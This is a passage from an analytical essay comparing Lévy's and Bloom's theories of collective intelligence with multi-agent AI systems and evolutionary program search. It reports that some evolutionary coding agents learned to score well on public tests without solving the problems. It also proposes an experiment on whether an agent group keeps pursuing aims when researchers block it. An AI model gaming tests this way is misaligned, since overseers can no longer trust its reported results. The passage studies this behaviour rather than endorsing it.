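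Andrea Baronchelli, one of the researchers behind the naming game, gives a more sober reading of the incident in *AI: the swarm is here*. He calls it coordination, not an awakening, and argues that a collective can remember, learn and solve problems without any single centre of experience. Lévy likewise denies that a collective has a consciousness of its own. Baronchelli adds that no commander needed a complete picture, because the shared messages made each discovery available to everyone.

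Rao separates three claims that commentators tend to treat as one. The agents clearly made plans, and to some extent they organised themselves, but nobody has shown that they invented a new ultimate goal. I think this is right, given the evidence so far. Rao also warns that words like "sacrifice" and "civilisation" imply much more than the records support. METR has a similar worry about its own work, because it relied on AI agents to read most of the material, and these often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying.

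A controlled experiment could test this better than rereading the records. Researchers could let a group like this one form in a sealed environment, with harmless tasks, and then replace its members one by one with agents that have easy tasks and nothing to gain from the group's projects. The new members would follow the group's rules and answer its messages, but the researchers would check privately that they hadn't adopted its aim. If the projects then stopped, the aim had belonged to the old members. If the group continued the projects, and found new ways to pursue them when the researchers blocked the old ones, it would have an aim that none of its members held.

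## How far networks of AI systems fit Lévy's and Bloom's accounts

Lévy's 1994 book is about people, and Bloom's 1998 paper is about bacteria, animals and people. Neither man considered language models, but Bloom presented his five elements as a summary of research on "biological and electronic learning machines", so applying them to software suits his purpose. Researchers who study AI networks also borrow from nature and society, though more loosely. Fan and colleagues, for instance, cite swarms and human civilisations as the inspiration for systems of many agents. The detailed comparisons below go further than these sources and are interpretations, except where attributed to a named source.

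### Conformity

In a bacterial colony, Bloom's conformity enforcer is the genome, which lets every cell respond to the same chemical signals. A model's parameters play the same role for its copies. Agents running on the same model can read each other's notes without first agreeing on a vocabulary, and they tend to approach a problem in the same way.

Bloom also describes a conformity that members acquire after birth. He reports that six-month-old babies can distinguish or produce the sounds of nearly every language, but lose about two thirds of this ability within four months as their brains adapt to the people around them. The later stages of training may narrow a language model in a similar way, by rewarding one helpful, polite manner of answering. Once agents work together, imitation makes them still more alike, as it did in the naming game. AI networks therefore meet Bloom's condition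 of conformity easily, but too much conformity could leave his loop with nothing to select from.

### How alike different models are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested how much language models' answers vary when a question has no single right answer. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and had each model answer every request 50 times. They tested more than 70 models and report 25 in detail. To measure how similar the answers were, they used a program that turned each one into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. Identical texts score 1 for similarity, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

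Answers from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". Jiang and colleagues warn that a team of different models may not be diverse if they share too much of their training.

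The comparison with unrelated requests makes these figures look more striking than they are. Two texts about time resemble each other even if one compares it to a river and the other to a thief. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured pairs of texts that answer the same request with different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after accounting for the shared request.

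Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 90% of the original answers to a request for a metaphor involving time mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may just be reproducing a human habit. Finding out would require human answers to the same requests.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave 22 models and 102 people three standard creativity tests, such as thinking of unusual uses for a fork. Individually, the models did as well as the people or better, but their answers were much more alike. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, compared 23 models with people on 390 requests in 13 languages:

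| Two answers to the same request | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From two different models | 0.750 |
| From two different people | 0.657 |

Using a second model instead of a second copy of the same model therefore closes about half the gap to human variety. The comparison had only about three human answers per request, and in Basque the people's answers were more alike than the models'. Still, the overall result agrees with Wenger and Kenett's, and the two results together are better evidence of a hivemind than the original study.

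None of this directly measures the diversity Bloom's theory requires, which has to include an approach that will work when conditions change. A group could produce many different metaphors for time and still have only one way to prove a theorem. The bacteria Bloom describes are clones that differ only because they receive different signals, so copies of one model could in principle differ if they had different roles and read different material.

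Attempts to restore variety have had mixed results, and varied wording is apparently much easier to get than varied ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, which more than tripled one measure of how widely the answers spread. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which chance could explain. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that prompts can make single ideas more novel, but different models still propose ideas in the same areas, mostly digital technology. *Beyond the Hivemind* (2026) had smaller models invent an unusual persona before answering and also changed how the software picks tokens. Neither change was enough alone, but the two together worked better.

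### Breeding programs

The remaining three elements are easiest to find in evolutionary program search, in which software keeps a population of programs, has language models alter them, and builds on the ones that score well. The best-known system is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) introduced in May of that year. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) compare its search process to natural selection.

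Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, describe an open-source system of the same type. One of its tasks was to fit 26 circles into a square without overlaps so that their radii add up to as much as possible. It works as follows:

1. The software copies a simple starting program into several separate populations, called islands.
2. It picks an island at random and then a parent program from it. One of its rules favours programs that score well and have had few offspring. A program with nine offspring gets a tenth of the weight of an equally good one with none.
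3. It picks a language model, which edits the parent, rewrites it or combines it with another program.
4. If the new program is almost identical to an existing one, a language model judges whether the difference matters. The software discards mere copies.
5. It runs the new program and records the score.
6. It raises the chances of models whose changes have helped. From time to time it also summarises what has worked, adds this advice to later prompts, and moves some programs between islands.

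After trying 150 programs, ShinkaEvolve found a better packing than AlphaEvolve, with a total of 2.63598 against 2.63586. The winning program placed the circles in a spiral, improved the layout by calculation, and then disturbed it at intervals to escape arrangements that no small change could improve.

The members of the group here are the programs, which fit Bloom's description of individuals as hypotheses better than the agents do. The models generate the diversity, and the filter in step 4 preserves it.

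### Judges, shifters and tournaments

Bloom's inner judges work inside the member, as when a group of bacteria responds to finding no food. ShinkaEvolve's score and the rewards that shape a model in training both come from outside. An agent that tests its own work comes closer to an inner judge. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), one long-running agent looks after each island and can run its own experiments before it submits a program for scoring. With all three language models tested, this system produced better programs for packing items into bins and for scheduling jobs on machines than an otherwise identical system whose agents couldn't experiment. The likeness to Bloom is still loose, because the agent judges its program and not its own worth. Unlike Bloom's helpless rats, it doesn't grow weak and withdraw after a failure.

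The resource shifter in ShinkaEvolve is almost literal. A model earns credit for each program it writes, before some rescaling, according to

credit = *e*^max(improvement, 0) − 1

where the improvement is over the parent or the starting program, whichever scored higher. An improvement of 0.1 earns about 0.105 and an improvement of 1 earns 1.72, so a leap ten times as large earns sixteen times the credit. A change that makes things worse costs nothing. Models with more credit get more of the work, though the software still tries the others now and then. In larger projects people have done the shifting, as when OpenAI's researchers moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes.

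Tournaments are the part of Bloom's account that these systems match least. ShinkaEvolve's islands exchange programs instead of competing, and each island's best program stays where it is. AgenticEvolve's agents see their neighbours' best work and decide whether to use it. *Evolving Towards Better Codes* (2026) started most of its eight islands with different mathematical approaches, which is a good way to generate diversity, but programs still moved between the islands every six generations. Competition between AI companies looks more like Bloom's tournament, since a company whose models fall behind can lose its customers.

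### Whether the loop earns its keep

A system can have most of Bloom's elements and gain little from them. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave ShinkaEvolve and two much simpler methods $20 each for nine mathematical problems. The first method asked a model for many separate programs and kept the best. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second also showed the model randomly chosen earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of their scores, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. ShinkaEvolve won on the circles, and it had only one run per problem, so luck may have affected the results. But the second method did about as well as ShinkaEvolve with no judges or shifters until the final choice.

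How a problem was formulated mattered more than which method was used. On one problem, where a lower score is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem, all three methods reached 0.3482.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems. About 30% of the lines that models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. Some of these lines may have been restored for good reason, but the repetition also suggests that the search keeps revisiting old ideas. Two of the four systems often learned to score well on the test without solving the problem. In one programming contest, ShinkaEvolve's score on the public test rose while its rating on hidden tests fell by 1,610 points. Bloom's loop has the same weakness whenever it allocates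 resources according to the wrong signal.

Bloom's view of diversity has better support. Georgiev and colleagues noticed that AlphaEvolve sometimes did better when it occasionally used cheaper models alongside the strongest ones than when it used only the strongest. They suggest that weaker models produce different ideas, though worse ones on average. They did not run a controlled test, and on a harder problem the cheap model couldn't produce the most elaborate solutions.

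### Lévy's conditions

In Lévy's account, knowledge is distributed when each member knows something the others don't. A thousand copies of one model don't meet this condition at the start of a job, because they all know the same things. They can meet it later, as each agent reads different documents or proves different lemmas. But this fits Lévy's idea only weakly, because the software can copy one agent's history to another in moments, while a hospital cleaner can't pass on twenty years of experience that way. Agents running different models fit the idea better. In the test on Colombian law, for example, some models answered questions that the best one got wrong.

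Agents can coordinate in real time more easily than people can, because a shared database can notify all of them of a change at once. But having the means to coordinate isn't enough, since agents on Moltbook could see each other's posts immediately and mostly ignored them.

A group has to identify its members' skills before it can mobilise them. ShinkaEvolve's record of which models have helped is a small inventory of one kind of skill. It is based on results, whereas Lévy's knowledge trees were based on what people said about themselves. Some teams fail to mobilise skills even after they have been identified. When researchers told teams of language models which member was the expert, the teams still compromised between the expert's views and everyone else's.

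AgenticEvolve partly resembles science, which Lévy held up as a model community. Its agents can all add to a common archive and read any program in it, including the failures. But Lévy also thought that collective intelligence works best when it coordinates "free individuals", and that it depends on their honesty and courage. AgenticEvolve's agents choose their experiments, but they can't switch to another problem or leave.

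Lévy's aim of enriching individuals is the hardest part of his account to apply to AI systems. If enrichment means becoming more capable, agents can gain it by learning from each other during a job, but they lose what they learned when the software discards their history. Training on a group's messages benefits later copies rather than the current members. If enrichment means having a better life, it applies only to beings whose lives can go well or badly, and Lévy has at times denied, and at other times strongly doubted, that AI systems have any inner life. He also wanted collectives to gain self-knowledge, but he meant it for "human individuals". A company could build a knowledge tree for its agents and find it very useful, but as far as anybody knows, the agents would not enjoy the recognition.

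### People and AI in one network

A mixed network of people and AI systems includes people whom it can enrich. Lévy and Heylighen both had such networks in mind, in which computers connect people and help them think. A good recent example is the project by Georgiev and colleagues, in which four researchers, including the mathematician Terence Tao, used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several.

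One problem was to find the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction, in a geometry with finitely many points. AlphaEvolve found a general way to build small sets of this kind. The researchers passed the method to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which proved that it works and derived a formula for the size of the sets. A third system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. This process resembles Heylighen's challenge propagation, in which each member does what it can and sends the rest to another, although here people decided which system to send the work to.

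At least one of the people also gained by Lévy's standard, since AlphaEvolve's results on two other problems inspired new papers by Tao. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Tao also says that quickly testing possible inequalities "greatly improves our intuition about these problems". The papers are firmer evidence than this comment, which is a user's testimony on the developer's own website.

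The people had to contribute a good deal. Setting up a problem usually took Georgiev and colleagues no more than a few hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding out which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions, working out what they wanted as they went along. Georgiev and colleagues ran an exploration without controls, so their results can't show how much better the mixed group did than mathematicians or AI systems would have done separately. They accept that experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements.

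A mixed network can also help its members individually while making them more alike. Wenger and Kenett describe an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which writers who had help from a language model produced more creative stories than writers who worked alone, but the helped writers' stories resembled each other more.

### Where the theories disagree

Lévy and Bloom would judge those writers differently. Each writer did better work, which is part of what Lévy wants from a collective. Bloom would say that the group had fewer hypotheses than before and was less ready for a change in what readers like. A team of 10,000 agents that solved a famous problem would satisfy Bloom more easily than Lévy. Bloom would ask only whether the team tried enough approaches and backed the right ones, while Lévy would also ask what anybody learned from it.

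Lévy and Bloom disagree most directly about members who fail. Bloom's "pitiless evaluators" cut them off from food and company, while Lévy considers it a waste to ignore or ridicule anyone's intelligence. If programs and agents have no interests, the dispute is no longer moral, but it is still practical, because an approach that fails now may be the one the group needs later. Program search draws on both views. AgenticEvolve, for example, rewards success but also keeps the best program of each type, such as the best at each level of complexity, even if other types score higher.

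Bloom's theory predicts that a group will learn less well if it loses one of the five elements. Peng and colleagues' comparison is one such test, and its result fits the prediction, though an agent also learns from experiments how to fix a program, not just how good it is. A more demanding test would change the scoring rule halfway through two searches with the same budget. The search that had kept unusual programs should recover faster than the one that had kept only the top scorers. To test tournaments, researchers could repeatedly take computing time from the worst island and give it to the best. On Bloom's account, these islands should do better than islands that only trade.

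Testing Lévy's theory requires teams that include people. Researchers could form teams of people and AI systems with the same models and budgets, and give half the teams an accurate, current picture of what every member can do. Lévy's theory predicts that these teams will solve more problems and that the people in them will be able to do more on their own afterwards. Bloom's theory makes no prediction about what people can do afterwards, so a team that outperformed the others while its people lost skills would be a success under his theory but a failure under Lévy's.

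The theories also differ on what would happen to a network after people leave it. Bloom's loop needs variety and a reliable source of rewards, but people don't have to supply them. Lévy thinks that AI gets its knowledge and meaning from people, so a network without new human work should eventually start to repeat itself. The groups that He and colleagues trained on their own messages kept improving for several generations, but on narrow tasks that people had designed. A fairer test would run for much longer on open-ended problems and give new human work to only half of the networks.
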